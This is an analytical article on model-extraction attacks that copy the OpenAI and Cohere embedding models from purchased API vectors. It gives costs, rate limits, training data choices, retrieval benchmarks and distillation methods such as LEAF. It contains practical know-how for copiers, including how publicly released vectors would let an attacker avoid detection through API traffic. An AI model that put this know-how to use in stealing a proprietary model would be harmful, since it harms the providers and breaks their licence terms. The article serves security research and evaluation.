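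Testing a copy can cost more than making it. Measuring how well a copy works in query-only use requires the victim's vectors for every document in the test collection. BioASQ, one of the collections Tamber and colleagues used, contains about 15 million biomedical abstracts averaging some 200 words. Encoding it would take at least three billion tokens, or about $390 at OpenAI's price, which is more than the study's most expensive attack. A thief could test on a smaller collection such as SciFact, also used in the study, which has only about 5,000 documents.

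A company that wanted to sell its copy might also have trouble with the licence for the training texts. Sanchez and Dehnad (2026), in *The Commercial Tax*, point out that Microsoft's licence describes MS MARCO as "intended for non-commercial research purposes only". They say this is probably why NVIDIA released its embedding model NV-Embed-v2 for non-commercial use only. This restriction is separate from OpenAI's and Cohere's terms. An attacker could avoid it by sending other texts to the API, but those might not work as well.

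Copying a model to save money makes sense mainly at high volume. Copying OpenAI's model with BERT base costs $165, which would instead buy 1.27 billion tokens from OpenAI, enough to encode about 16 million passages of 80 tokens or nearly 160 million queries of eight tokens. The copy also needs a computer to run on. A firm with a few million documents and modest traffic would save little or nothing, while a large search service could recover the cost quickly. The other motives that Tamber and colleagues list, such as privacy and speed, do not depend on volume.

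### Vectors that Cohere gave away

An attacker could have copied Cohere's model without buying any training vectors. Tamber and colleagues found that Cohere had published its vectors for the MS MARCO passages and most of the training queries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It had also published vectors for many of the queries and document collections in BEIR.

Using them would cut the cost of the attack from $145 to $77, all of it for GPU time. The BEIR vectors would also save an attacker much of the cost of testing query-only use. Cohere could not detect the copying by watching its API traffic, because the attacker would not send it an unusual number of requests.

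The researchers note that many academics probably welcome the free vectors, which let a university group study search over millions of documents without a budget for API calls. But if a provider releases vectors for a large, varied collection to researchers, copiers can use them as training data.

### The same attack at 2026 prices

OpenAI released text-embedding-3-large on January 25, 2024, according to its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), and has not replaced it since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page still listed it as the company's "most capable embedding model", at the same price of $0.13 per million tokens. The vectors for the full attack would therefore still cost $88.

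An attacker willing to wait could get the vectors for half price, because OpenAI discounts batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later. An OpenAI staff member confirmed a batch price of $0.065 in the forum thread *Pricing discrepancy for embedding models between Pricing page and Model docs*. At that price the vectors cost $44, and the attack with BERT base costs $121 in total if GPU rental is still $0.74 an hour.

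OpenAI's rate limits would not be much of an obstacle either. Customers on the lowest paid tier can send up to 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. At one text per request, they could collect all 9.2 million vectors in about 31 hours, or the 100,000 needed for a small attack in 20 minutes.

Cohere has released two generations of embedding models since embed-english-v3.0. It launched Embed 4 in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cohere releases Embed 4* (2025), and introduced two models in its *Embed 5* announcement of September 30, 2026. Cohere now lists embed-v5.0-pro as its most capable embedding model but still offers embed-english-v3.0. In release notes that open with *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter*, Cohere recommends embed-english-v3.0 as a replacement for an English model that it retired in April 2026.

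Cohere's announcement gives a price for Embed 5 Fast, the cheaper of the two new models. The older models' prices come from a third-party tracker, CostBench's *All Cohere Embed Plans & Pricing*, which last checked them in August 2026. The last column shows the cost of 680 million tokens at each price, although newer models may split the same text into a different number of tokens.

| Model | Position in late 2026 | Price per million tokens | Vectors for the full attack |
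|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | OpenAI's most capable | $0.13, or $0.065 by batch | $88, or $44 by batch |
| embed-english-v3.0 | two generations old, still on offer | $0.10 | $68 |
| Embed 4 | previous generation | $0.12 | $82 |
| Embed 5 Fast | current, cheaper version | $0.08 | $54 |

Vectors from one of Cohere's newest models thus cost less than those from the model that Tamber and colleagues copied. The Pro and Fast versions of Embed 5 also share an embedding space, so customers can encode documents with Pro and queries with Fast. In principle, an attacker could train a copy on the cheaper Fast vectors and use it to search documents encoded with Pro.

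It is unclear how good a copy of Embed 5 would be. Cohere says Embed 5 Fast has about 1 billion weights and Pro about 2.4 billion, compared with 110 million in BERT base. Both accept images and texts of up to 128,000 tokens in more than 100 languages. English passages of 80 tokens would cover only a small part of that range, and an attacker who wanted to copy the rest would have to pay for embeddings of longer and more varied texts.

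OpenAI's best embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, is also no longer the best available. Sanchez and Dehnad tested it in 2026 alongside twelve others on questions that require several linked passages. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, released in July 2026, found at least 2.5 percentage points more of the needed passages in its top five results than OpenAI's model. Companies may run the NVIDIA model on their own computers and use it commercially without a fee. Anyone who just wants good local embeddings can download it, so the stronger reason to copy OpenAI's model today is to search documents that OpenAI's model has already encoded.

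## How well the OpenAI and Cohere copies search

Tamber and colleagues tested their copies on familiar text by searching MS MARCO with new queries from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. For unfamiliar text, they used 17 of the 18 test sets in *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a collection assembled to measure how search models cope with subjects and tasks outside their training data. The sets range from medical literature and news to fact checking and duplicate questions.

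The table gives average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, when the copy encodes both the queries and the documents.

| Model | Backbone | Two MS MARCO tests | 17 BEIR sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's original | undisclosed | 71.1 | 52.8 |
| Copy, 2025 version | BERT large | 71.8 | 47.1 |
| Copy, 2024 version | Contriever | 70.8 | 45.3 |
| OpenAI's original | undisclosed | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy, 2025 version | BERT large | 68.8 | 46.7 |
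| Copy, 2024 version | Contriever | 68.1 | 43.3 |

On MS MARCO, the larger copy of Cohere's model scored 0.7 points higher than the original. This difference means little, because the two tests together have fewer than 100 judged queries. The tests also favour the copies, which were trained on the original models' vectors for about nine-tenths of the passages they searched.

On BEIR, both BERT large copies scored about 89% as high as the models they copied. The 2025 copies that started from BERT base averaged 45.9 for Cohere (87% of the original's score) and 43.5 for OpenAI (83%).

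### Where the copies fall behind

Results differ widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. The table below shows results for the 2024 copies on nine of the 17 test sets. These copies are the same size as BERT base, and their BEIR averages are within 0.6 points of those of the 2025 copies that started from BERT base.

| Test set | What the search has to find | Documents | Relevant per query | Cohere: original → copy | OpenAI: original → copy |
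|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | research abstracts that bear on a scientific claim | 5,183 | 1.1 | 71.8 → 69.2 | 76.1 → 65.9 |
| Quora | duplicates of a question | 523,000 | 1.6 | 88.7 → 81.2 | 88.9 → 87.6 |
| Robust04 | news articles on a topic | 528,000 | 70 | 54.1 → 51.3 | 58.0 → 50.0 |
| DBPedia | Wikipedia entries for people, places and things | 4.6 million | 38 | 43.4 → 40.6 | 43.4 → 39.1 |
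| HotpotQA | two Wikipedia passages that together answer a question | 5.2 million | 2.0 | 70.7 → 66.3 | 69.7 → 50.6 |
| Natural Questions | a Wikipedia passage that answers a question | 2.7 million | 1.2 | 61.6 → 48.7 | 58.6 → 45.0 |
| FEVER | Wikipedia text that supports or refutes a claim | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 89.0 → 67.7 | 84.7 → 61.6 |
| TREC-COVID | research papers on the coronavirus | 171,000 | 494 | 81.8 → 69.3 | 76.9 → 61.1 |
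| BioASQ | biomedical abstracts that answer a question | 14.9 million | 4.7 | 45.7 → 33.1 | 41.0 → 25.6 |

The copy of OpenAI's model nearly matches the original on Quora, and the copy of Cohere's model comes close on SciFact. Both copies lose more than 20 points on FEVER. The losses on FEVER and Natural Questions are not due to chance, because those datasets have 6,666 and 3,452 queries. TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, so its scores are less certain.

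The copies lose less on recall@100 than on nDCG@10. Across BEIR, the 2024 copy of Cohere's model kept 94% of the original's recall but only 86% of its nDCG@10. The copy of OpenAI's model kept 90% and 82%. On FEVER, recall for the copy of Cohere's model fell only from 96.5 to 94.0, so the right article was usually still among the first hundred results but further down the list. A system that uses a second model to re-sort those results would lose less than the nDCG@10 scores imply.

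### Why training on one collection could cause this

The length of the test documents does not explain the pattern in these results. The MS MARCO passages used for training average 56 words, by Thakur and colleagues' count. Robust04's articles average 466 words, yet the copy of Cohere's model lost only 2.8 points there. FEVER's documents average 85 words and those in Natural Questions 79, not much longer than the training passages.

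The number of relevant documents per query fits the pattern better. A typical FEVER query has one relevant article among 5.4 million. If a small error in the copy's vectors moves that article from first place to second, the query's nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.63. A Robust04 query has about 70 relevant articles, so if a similar error swaps two neighbouring articles, both may be relevant, which leaves the score unchanged. SciFact also has about one relevant abstract per query, but the search covers only 5,183 abstracts, so fewer can outrank it.

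Some losses probably come from differences in subject matter. Microsoft released MS MARCO in 2016, before COVID-19, so the training pairs included none of the victim's embeddings of text about the disease. BioASQ's biomedical abstracts also use many words that are rare on ordinary web pages.

The difference in document format may also contribute to the losses. MS MARCO passages have no titles, whereas 13 of the 17 BEIR sets include a title with each document. The copy of Cohere's model lost an average of 8.3 points on those 13 sets and 4.7 on the other four. The copy of OpenAI's model lost 9.8 and 7.2 points, respectively. With only four sets in one group, the difference could easily be a coincidence.

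An experiment with a public model suggests a further cause, the victims' training. In *Arctic-Embed*, Merrick, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the data company Snowflake trained BERT base for search in two stages. The first stage used 308 million pairs of related texts, mostly from web search. The second used about a million examples, including the public training data for FEVER, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each of these examples also contained "hard negatives", documents that look relevant but are not. The second stage raised the score on FEVER from 71.7 to 87.6, on Natural Questions from 46.9 to 60.4 and on HotpotQA from 57.8 to 71.8. It added only 1.2 points on SciFact and 0.1 on Quora.

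The copies' scores on FEVER and Natural Questions are close to those of a model that has completed only the first stage of training. If OpenAI and Cohere also trained on such examples, as many developers do, their models learned fine distinctions between Wikipedia passages that a copier would not learn from the vectors of ordinary web pages. Neither company has disclosed enough to confirm this. Cohere reports only that it trained its model on nearly a billion English pairs. A copier could test this explanation cheaply by adding Wikipedia passages to the texts sent to the API. Tamber and colleagues expect more varied texts to help.

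### Using the copy only for queries

A customer can use a copy in three ways. The copy can encode both the documents and the queries, which removes the need for the API. It can encode only the documents while the API encodes the queries, which suits a large archive that few people search. Or it can encode only the queries, which are then used to search documents that the API has already encoded.

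In the 2025 version, query-only use kept 98% of Cohere's BEIR score and 90% of OpenAI's. The 2024 copies kept 98% and 86%:

| BEIR average, 2024 version | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original encodes everything | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Copy encodes queries only | 51.6 | 45.3 |
| Copy encodes everything | 45.3 | 43.3 |

Tamber and colleagues explain the advantage of query-only use by the smaller room for error. Let q and d be the victim's vectors for a query and a document, and let e and f be the copy's errors on them. When the copy encodes both texts, the document's score is

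(q + e) · (d + f) = q · d + e · d + q · f + e · f

With query-only use, f is zero and the last two terms disappear.

For Cohere, most of the loss comes from those last two terms. When the copy encoded only the queries, it scored 86.8 on FEVER, compared with 67.7 when it encoded everything and 89.0 for the original. On Natural Questions, it scored 61.2, 0.4 points below the original. The copy encodes the queries well but the Wikipedia passages poorly. This makes sense because queries vary less than documents. Queries in nearly all the BEIR sets are a few keywords or a single sentence, much like the web queries in the training data, while the documents range from tweets to news articles.

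ArguAna is the exception. Its queries are whole arguments, averaging 193 words, and the task is to find the best counterargument to each. Using the copy of Cohere's model only for queries lowered nDCG@10 on ArguAna from 54.0 to 43.0, more than half of the total loss across the 17 sets. On the other 16 sets, the copy kept about 99% of the original's score.

For OpenAI, the copy's query vectors are less accurate. Tamber and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's model is not built on BERT, which would give a BERT copy more to learn. OpenAI's vectors are also harder to copy because they have 3,072 dimensions. A copy built on BERT base covers only 768 of them, so any part of a document's vector outside those 768 adds nothing to its score. Cohere's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so a BERT base copy misses at most a quarter of them. Using BERT large, which produces 1,024 numbers, would remove this limit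 for Cohere and ease it for OpenAI.

However, the limit cannot explain the whole loss. Snowflake (2024) reports that OpenAI's vectors keep 93% of their retrieval score when cut to their first 256 numbers. A copy that reproduced those 256 numbers perfectly and returned zeros for the rest should therefore keep roughly 93% in query-only use. The 2024 copy had three times as many dimensions but kept only 86%, so much of its loss must come from imperfect training.

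A copy can perform worse when it encodes only the queries than when it encodes everything. This would happen if all its vectors were rotated in the same way relative to the original's. Copies of OpenAI's model that were trained on little data showed a similar gap. With 100,000 training pairs, the copy averaged 58.5 on the two MS MARCO tests when it encoded everything and 55.7 when it encoded only queries. With all 8.7 million pairs, the averages were almost equal, at 68.1 and 68.3.

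More data did not solve the problem on TREC-COVID. The fully trained copy of OpenAI's model scored 61.1 when it encoded both queries and documents, and 49.6 when it encoded only the queries and OpenAI's model encoded the documents. The original scored 76.9. The copy may consistently place pandemic terms in the wrong region of the embedding space, so that its queries are still close to its own documents but not to OpenAI's.

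### What query-only use is worth

Using a copy saves little in fees, since a million queries of eight tokens cost about $1 at OpenAI's price. Speed and privacy are better reasons to use one, but Cohere offers both to customers who run its model in their own Amazon cloud account, where it advertises query encoding in as little as 5 milliseconds. A customer who can arrange that gets the original model's full quality rather than the 98% that a copy provides.

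A copy can also keep an archive searchable after the provider retires the model that encoded it. A firm that still has the text can usually encode it again with another model at modest cost, so the copy is more useful when the text is gone, the archive is very large, or the firm got the vectors from someone else without the right to reuse the documents.

A loss of about one point may be acceptable for a search engine built on Cohere's vectors. The loss of five to seven points with OpenAI's is harder to justify to save $1 per million queries.

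### Shorter vectors and a copy of both models

A copy's short 768-number vectors work almost as well for search as its full-length ones. In the 2024 comparison on seven tests, the copy of OpenAI's model scored 0.7 points lower on average with the short vectors. Nearly all of that drop came from TREC-COVID, where the score fell from 65.4 to 61.1. The averages on the other six tests differed by only 0.1.

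At four bytes per number, a million OpenAI vectors take up 12.3 gigabytes, and a million of the copy's shorter vectors take up 3.1. But customers who only want smaller vectors can shorten the ones they buy from OpenAI. Shortened to 256 numbers, OpenAI's vectors take up a third as much space as the copy's short vectors and lose only 7% of their retrieval score, less than either version's copy loses.

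The copy trained on both victims scored higher than the copies trained on only one. In the 2025 version it averaged 57.7 on a selection of tests, compared with 56.7 and 55.0 for the other copies. The two originals scored 59.1 and 60.2 on the same tests.

The improvement in the 2024 version was small, but the joint copy beat both single-victim copies on six of the seven tests, all except TREC-COVID. The joint copy kept most of the joined vectors' advantage over Cohere's alone. Its output contains a section for each company's vectors, so a customer could in principle split the output and search documents encoded by either company's model, though Tamber and colleagues report no test of this.

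### Did the attack replicate the originals?

Tamber and colleagues wrote in their 2024 abstract that the attack could "replicate the retrieval effectiveness" of the commercial models. On MS MARCO, this is true for Cohere's model and nearly true for OpenAI's. On BEIR, a figure such as 89% overstates how close the copies are to the originals, because even simple methods score far above zero.

BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no neural network. Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested it alongside several public models in *Resources for Brewing BEIR*. On the 17 sets that Tamber and colleagues used, BM25 averages 43.7. Cohere's original scores 9.1 points higher and its BERT large copy 3.4 points higher, so the copy retains just over a third of the original's advantage over BM25.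 The fraction is about the same for OpenAI. The 2025 BERT base copy of OpenAI's model scored 43.5, slightly below BM25.

Kamalloo and colleagues also tested a version of Contriever that its developers had trained further on MS MARCO's human relevance labels. The 2024 copies started from Contriever without that extra training and also trained on MS MARCO passages and queries, but with purchased vectors instead of the labels. The label-trained Contriever averaged 45.4 on the 17 sets, compared with 45.3 for the copy of Cohere's model and 43.3 for the copy of OpenAI's. The purchased vectors were therefore no better than the free labels as training data for search outside MS MARCO. They seem to have been worse for FEVER, where the label-trained Contriever scored 75.8 and BM25 scored 75.3, both well above the two copies.

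A third public model, SPLADE, averaged 48.2, higher than either BERT large copy. SPLADE is also built on a BERT-type network, but it represents a text as a long list of weighted words instead of a short embedding.

### A public embedding model of the same size

Snowflake's arctic-embed-m-v1.5 is a closer match for the smaller copies. It has BERT base's architecture and about 110 million weights, and anyone may download it and use it commercially. Snowflake released it in July 2024, the same year as the first copies. *LEAF* (Vujanic and Rückstieß, 2025) lists its scores on 14 BEIR datasets, 13 of which Tamber and colleagues also used.

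Two of the 13 test sets, ArguAna and Climate-FEVER, are unsuitable for comparison. The Arctic scores come from the public leaderboard of MTEB, a benchmark that includes much of BEIR. Cohere's original scores 61.5 and 38.4 on MTEB's versions of these two tests, but Tamber and colleagues measured 54.0 and 25.9 for the same model, so the two groups must have run the tests differently. On the other 11 sets, the scores for Cohere's original agree to within 0.2 points.

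| Test set | Copy of Cohere's model (2024) | Copy of OpenAI's model (2024) | arctic-embed-m-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 40.6 | 39.1 | 45.6 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 34.9 | 36.2 | 42.4 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 36.6 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| Quora | 81.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| SCIDOCS (related papers) | 17.2 | 15.8 | 21.5 |
| SciFact | 69.2 | 65.9 | 71.6 |
| Touché (arguments) | 27.7 | 27.4 | 31.4 |
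| TREC-COVID | 69.3 | 61.1 | 84.6 |
| **Average of these 8** | 47.1 | 46.3 | 52.6 |
| FEVER | 67.7 | 61.6 | 88.4 |
| HotpotQA | 66.3 | 50.6 | 72.2 |
| Natural Questions | 48.7 | 45.0 | 62.5 |
| **Average of all 11** | 50.9 | 48.0 | 58.5 |

The Arctic model scored higher than the copy of Cohere's model on ten of the 11 sets and higher than the copy of OpenAI's on nine. Its average of 58.5 was about the same as those of the originals, 58.2 for Cohere's and 58.8 for OpenAI's.

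The last three sets give the Arctic model an unfair advantage. Merrick and colleagues trained its predecessor on data made for those sets, and Snowflake describes version 1.5 as an incremental release, so it was probably trained on similar data. Leaving out those sets reduces Arctic's lead to 5.5 points over the copy of Cohere's model and 6.3 over the copy of OpenAI's. The larger 2025 copies would probably not close the gap, since moving from BERT base to BERT large raised the BEIR average by only 1.2 points for the Cohere copy and 3.2 for the OpenAI copy.

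A network the size of BERT base can therefore search about as well as the commercial models on these tests, so the copies' small size cannot be the only reason they fall short. The comparison doesn't show that copying is a worse way to train, because Snowflake used far more data and computing. Its first version trained for about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs (roughly 200 GPU hours), and version 1.5 trained for longer. The 2024 copies trained for 98 hours on a single older GPU, with 8.7 million pairs and no relevance labels.

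The Arctic model also had an easier task in one respect, because it could use any arrangement of vectors that put relevant documents near their queries, while a copy has to reproduce the original model's arrangement. A firm that still has its documents can avoid that constraint by encoding them again with the Arctic model, without paying API fees.

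## How close a copy's vectors can get: LEAF and an amateur copy

Snowflake's Arctic model, which outscored the commercial copies, has itself been copied. Robin Vujanic and Thomas Rückstieß, researchers at the database company MongoDB, used it as a teacher for LEAF, a distillation method they published at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026. Their distillation was permitted because the models they copied were openly licensed, but they trained only on text-vector pairs, which any API customer can collect. Their results therefore indicate how close a careful copier could get to a commercial model.

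LEAF describes two copies with 23 million weights each. The search model, leaf-ir, is a copy of arctic-embed-m-v1.5, which has 109 million weights. The general-purpose model, leaf-mt, is a copy of mxbai-embed-large-v1, which has 335 million.

### Training on distance alone

Both copies start from MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public network with six layers. As in the Waterloo copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's models, the network averages its token vectors, and a linear layer converts the average to the teacher's number of dimensions, from 384 to 768 for leaf-ir. The Arctic model's vectors have length 1, so leaf-ir also scales its output to length 1. The vectors of leaf-mt's teacher vary in length, so leaf-mt omits that step.

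The loss for each text is the distance between the copy's vector yᵢ and the teacher's vector tᵢ:

Lᵢ = ‖yᵢ − tᵢ‖

For vectors of length 1, this equals √(2 − 2 cos(yᵢ, tᵢ)), so it has the same minimum as the cosine loss used at Waterloo. But it gives more weight than the cosine loss does to texts that the copy already encodes fairly well. Raising a text's cosine from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the distance by 0.010, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers it by 0.033.

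Vujanic and Rückstieß used about 4.7 million documents and 1.9 million queries. The documents include 3 million web pages, 900,000 news articles, 30,000 single tokens from BERT's vocabulary, and 800,000 definitions and facts that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for a list of English words. The queries are mostly questions from Amazon shoppers, MS MARCO searches and biomedical questions. Queries make up 28% of the texts, compared with 8% in the Waterloo attack.

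In a test with one pass through the data, Vujanic and Rückstieß found that queries contributed more than documents, though the best results needed both. The test and part of the training data both used MS MARCO queries, which probably exaggerated the benefit of queries.

They trained in batches of only 32 texts. After one pass, the average distance to the teacher was 0.42 with batches of 32 and 0.46 with batches of 256, perhaps because larger batches mean fewer updates per pass. A contrastive loss usually needs large batches to supply enough texts for comparison, but a distance loss does not.

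Each copy took 30 passes and had a budget of 100 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. At $1.30 an hour, the rate for the faster GPU in the 2024 Waterloo attack, 100 hours would cost $130. Someone using the same texts to copy a commercial model would also have to buy the vectors. Cut at 512 tokens each, the web pages and news articles would total at most 2 billion tokens, which would cost $260 to embed with text-embedding-3-large or $40 with text-embedding-3-small. The other texts are short and would add little.

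Access to the teacher's inner layers did not help. Vujanic and Rückstieß added losses from three older distillation methods that also match the teacher's internal activity. After one training pass, the copy trained on distance alone scored 60.7 on a small MS MARCO search test, while the copies with an added loss scored between 53.7 and 55.3. They caution that more experiments might change this result, but it gives no sign that an API customer loses much by seeing only the final vectors.

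Those older methods work only if the copy and the teacher split text into the same tokens, so leaf-ir must share its teacher's tokenizer. A copier of OpenAI's model would still lack this advantage, because OpenAI's embedding models split text differently from BERT.

A copier may also be able to improve on LEAF's simple loss. Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026) report in *jina-embeddings-v5-text* that small models trained with both distillation and a contrastive loss did better than those trained with either alone. But a contrastive loss is risky for a copier who wants query-only use, because it can pull the copy's vectors away from the victim's.

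### What the copies keep

On 14 BEIR test sets, leaf-ir averages 53.9 and its teacher 56.1, so the copy keeps 96% of the score with 4.7 times fewer weights. The keyword formula BM25 averages 42.5 on the same sets, which means leaf-ir keeps 84% of its teacher's advantage over BM25. The best Waterloo copies keep just over a third, on a slightly different selection of test sets. When leaf-ir encodes only the queries, its average rises to 54.8.

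The result also suggests that copying is a good way to train a small model. Snowflake trained its own 23-million-weight model, arctic-embed-xs, with the same procedure and data as the teacher, but it averages 50.9. Vujanic and Rückstieß conclude that small networks can learn to reproduce a good arrangement of vectors more easily than they can develop one.

LEAF's developers tested leaf-mt on the English version of MTEB v2, a benchmark with 41 datasets and seven types of task. It averages 59.4, compared with 62.0 for its teacher. All scores in the table have a maximum of 100, but the measures differ between rows.

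| Type of task | Teacher | leaf-mt encodes everything | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 84.4 | 82.8 | 98% |
| Clustering | 47.5 | 46.5 | 98% |
| Re-sorting search results | 48.1 | 46.9 | 98% |
| Classification | 79.1 | 76.9 | 97% |
| Recognizing matching pairs | 87.2 | 84.5 | 97% |
| Judging summaries | 32.6 | 30.9 | 95% |
| Search | 55.4 | 47.3 | 85% |

The sentence-similarity score is an average over nine datasets, and the copy loses at most 2.8 points on any of them. However, the copy was unlikely to fall far behind the original on this test, since two earlier public models of the same size score 79.0 and 76.2.

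Copying errors hurt search much more than sentence similarity, as the earlier comparison with classification suggests. A similarity test includes both sentence pairs with nearly the same meaning and unrelated pairs, so small errors in the cosine rarely change how the pairs rank. A developer who tested a copy only on sentence similarity would therefore overestimate how well it searches.

Leaf-mt has the same weak spots as the Waterloo copies. On a reduced version of the fact-checking test FEVER, it scores 72.5 and its teacher 86.5. On TREC-COVID, the scores are 52.5 and 75.5. When leaf-mt encodes only the queries and the teacher encodes the documents, the TREC-COVID score rises to 73.0, which indicates that leaf-mt encodes queries well but documents poorly.

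The other LEAF copy, leaf-ir, loses only 1.8 points on the full FEVER test and 4.3 on TREC-COVID. Both copies used the same texts and the same starting network, so the texts cannot explain the difference. The teachers are a more likely cause, since leaf-mt's teacher is three times as large as leaf-ir's, the Arctic model, and has longer vectors. If a larger public teacher is this much harder to copy for search, an undisclosed commercial model could be too, even with LEAF's more varied texts.

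### Shortened and coarsely stored vectors

OpenAI's customers can shorten their vectors because OpenAI trained its models to put the most useful information first, a method called Matryoshka representation learning. Google's gemini-embedding-001 uses it too. Choi (2025), in *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*, recommends vectors of 3,072, 1,536 or 768 numbers for the best quality.

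LEAF copies inherit this property without being trained for it. As the vectors are cut to fewer numbers, leaf-ir's search scores fall at almost the same rate as its teacher's. This is because the copy is trained to match the teacher's vectors number by number. If the whole error vector has length 0.3, the part of it in the first 256 numbers can't be longer than 0.3.

The copies also lose no more quality than their teachers when their vectors are stored less precisely. Storing each number in one byte instead of four reduces a million 768-number vectors from 3.1 gigabytes to 0.77. Storing only whether each number is positive or negative reduces them to about 0.1 gigabytes. Small copying errors change the sign only of numbers near zero.

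Distillation can match a teacher's similarity scores instead of its vectors. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) trained a model with 480 million weights partly this way. For each query, the method converts the teacher's cosines with a set of candidate texts into a probability distribution, and the loss measures how far the student's distribution differs from it. The two models can have vectors of different lengths. But matching scores doesn't determine the orientation of the vectors, so a model trained only this way could not be relied on to search the teacher's stored documents or to produce vectors that can be shortened as the teacher's can.

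### How much error search can tolerate

Even the best version of leaf-ir stayed at an average distance of about 0.3 from its teacher on texts held out from training. Since both models return vectors of length 1, the distance converts to a cosine:

cos = 1 − d² / 2 = 1 − 0.3² / 2 = 0.955

The average cosine must be slightly lower than this, because texts with large errors count for more when the distance is squared. About 0.95 is a reasonable estimate. The conversion does not work for leaf-mt, because its teacher returns vectors of varying length.

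Vujanic and Rückstieß call the amount of error that a search system can tolerate without a noticeable loss its "robustness margin". To estimate it, they saved leaf-ir after each pass and plotted its search score against its distance from the teacher. The scores rose roughly in a straight line as the distance fell, and the line, when extended, reached the teacher's score before the distance reached zero. No saved version reached that point, so the margin is an extrapolation. At a distance of 0.3, the copy still loses about two points on BEIR.

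An example search shows why such a distance affects results so little. The researchers searched 100,000 news articles for "best marvel movie". When leaf-ir encoded only the query, it returned nine of the teacher's top ten articles according to the paper's lists, though the text gives the number as eight. The scores of those nine changed by an average of 0.008. An error of length 0.3 in a random direction in 768 dimensions would change a score by about the same amount on average.

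When leaf-ir encoded the articles as well, it again returned nine of the ten, but the average change in score increased to 0.015. The score of an article about the series *X-Men '97* rose by 0.059, and the article moved from fourth place to second.

The error also varies from text to text. Everyday health questions such as "Is obesity a disease?" had distances of about 0.2 (cosine 0.98), while the title "Novel DC-DC Multilevel Boost Converter" had a distance of 0.48 (cosine 0.88). The worst document had a distance of 0.64 (cosine 0.80). Vujanic and Rückstieß attribute the larger errors to technical terms, programming code and foreign languages, which their training data lacked. A copier should therefore buy vectors for the kinds of text the copy will handle.

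Commercial services do not always return exactly the same vector for the same text. In the OpenAI forum thread *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a customer sent the title "War Stories On The Path To Least Privilege" to text-embedding-3-small twice in a row. About a quarter of the time, the two vectors were 0.252 apart, with a cosine of 0.968. That is not much closer than leaf-ir's vector is to its teacher's on an average text. The case seems unusual, since another user repeated a different comparison 100 times and saw the similarity change by only about 0.0001.

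### A copy of text-embedding-3-small

A Hugging Face user called Kabumbus used one of the LEAF models to copy text-embedding-3-small, OpenAI's cheaper embedding model. The result, *Distilled Embedding Model (1536-d)*, is much less accurate than LEAF. Its vectors have an average cosine similarity of only 0.50 to 0.54 with OpenAI's, which the copy's documentation calls "not a tight alignment".

Kabumbus started from leaf-mt, replaced its output layer with one that produces 1,536 numbers, and trained the model on 3.5 million texts with OpenAI's vectors. Some of the texts came from a published collection of 100,000 DBpedia entries, which are short descriptions from Wikipedia. The rest were from Tatoeba, a multilingual collection of example sentences. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small* page lists a price of $0.02 per million tokens, so 3.4 million sentences of 20 tokens each would cost about $1.40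 to embed.

| | leaf-ir (permitted) | Amateur copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model copied | arctic-embed-m-v1.5 | text-embedding-3-small |
| Length of its vectors | 768 | 1,536 |
| Training texts | 6.6 million, in English | 3.5 million, mostly in many languages |
| Layers trained | all six and the output layer | last two and the output layer |
| Passes through the data | 30 | 10 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
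| Time on one A100 | up to 100 hours | 5 hours |
| Cosine with the original | about 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.54 |

A cosine of 0.5 may be even worse than it looks. A useless copy could return the same vector for every text, pointing in the average direction of OpenAI's vectors. Its average cosine with them would be √c, where c is the average cosine between OpenAI's vectors for different texts. If c were 0.25, the useless copy would score 0.5.

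The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* gives some idea of c. OpenAI's newer models give "Jamaica" and "apple" a cosine of about 0.2, and "apple" and "orange" 0.45 to 0.47. The average over five assorted words is about 0.43. Five words are too few to establish c for encyclopedia entries, but they show that the amateur copy might be only slightly better than a fixed vector. OpenAI's older ada-002 gave the same words an average of about 0.85, so a cosine that is good for a copy of one model could be meaningless for a copy of another.

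For query-only use, a rough calculation shows how much the difference between 0.52 and 0.95 matters. Suppose a relevant document scores 0.05 higher than an irrelevant one, and the copy's errors point in random directions. A copy with a cosine of 0.52 would rank the two in the wrong order about one time in five. A copy with leaf-ir's cosine and vector length would do so less than once in a thousand. Real errors are not random, and Kabumbus published no search scores, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

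The copy's stated purpose is to produce embeddings locally, for example in a web browser. A compressed version takes up 57 megabytes. The documentation recommends using the copy for both queries and documents, and warns that using it to search stored OpenAI vectors could worsen the ranking.

Someone who follows that advice doesn't need a copy of OpenAI's model. The unmodified leaf-mt also runs locally and is almost as good as the model that Kabumbus copied. In a company blog post, Vujanic and Rückstieß report MTEB v2 scores, averaged over datasets, of 63.97 for leaf-mt and 64.56 for text-embedding-3-small. The extra training is useful mainly for compatibility with OpenAI's vectors, which the copy largely failed to achieve.

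### Possible reasons for the gap

The amateur copy differs from leaf-ir in many ways, and nobody has tested the differences separately. Still, some explanations are less likely than others.

The short training time of five hours is an unlikely cause, because leaf-ir reached a distance of 0.42 (a cosine of 0.91) after a single pass that took about three hours. The loss is also an unlikely cause, because Kabumbus used the same cosine loss that worked for the Waterloo team.

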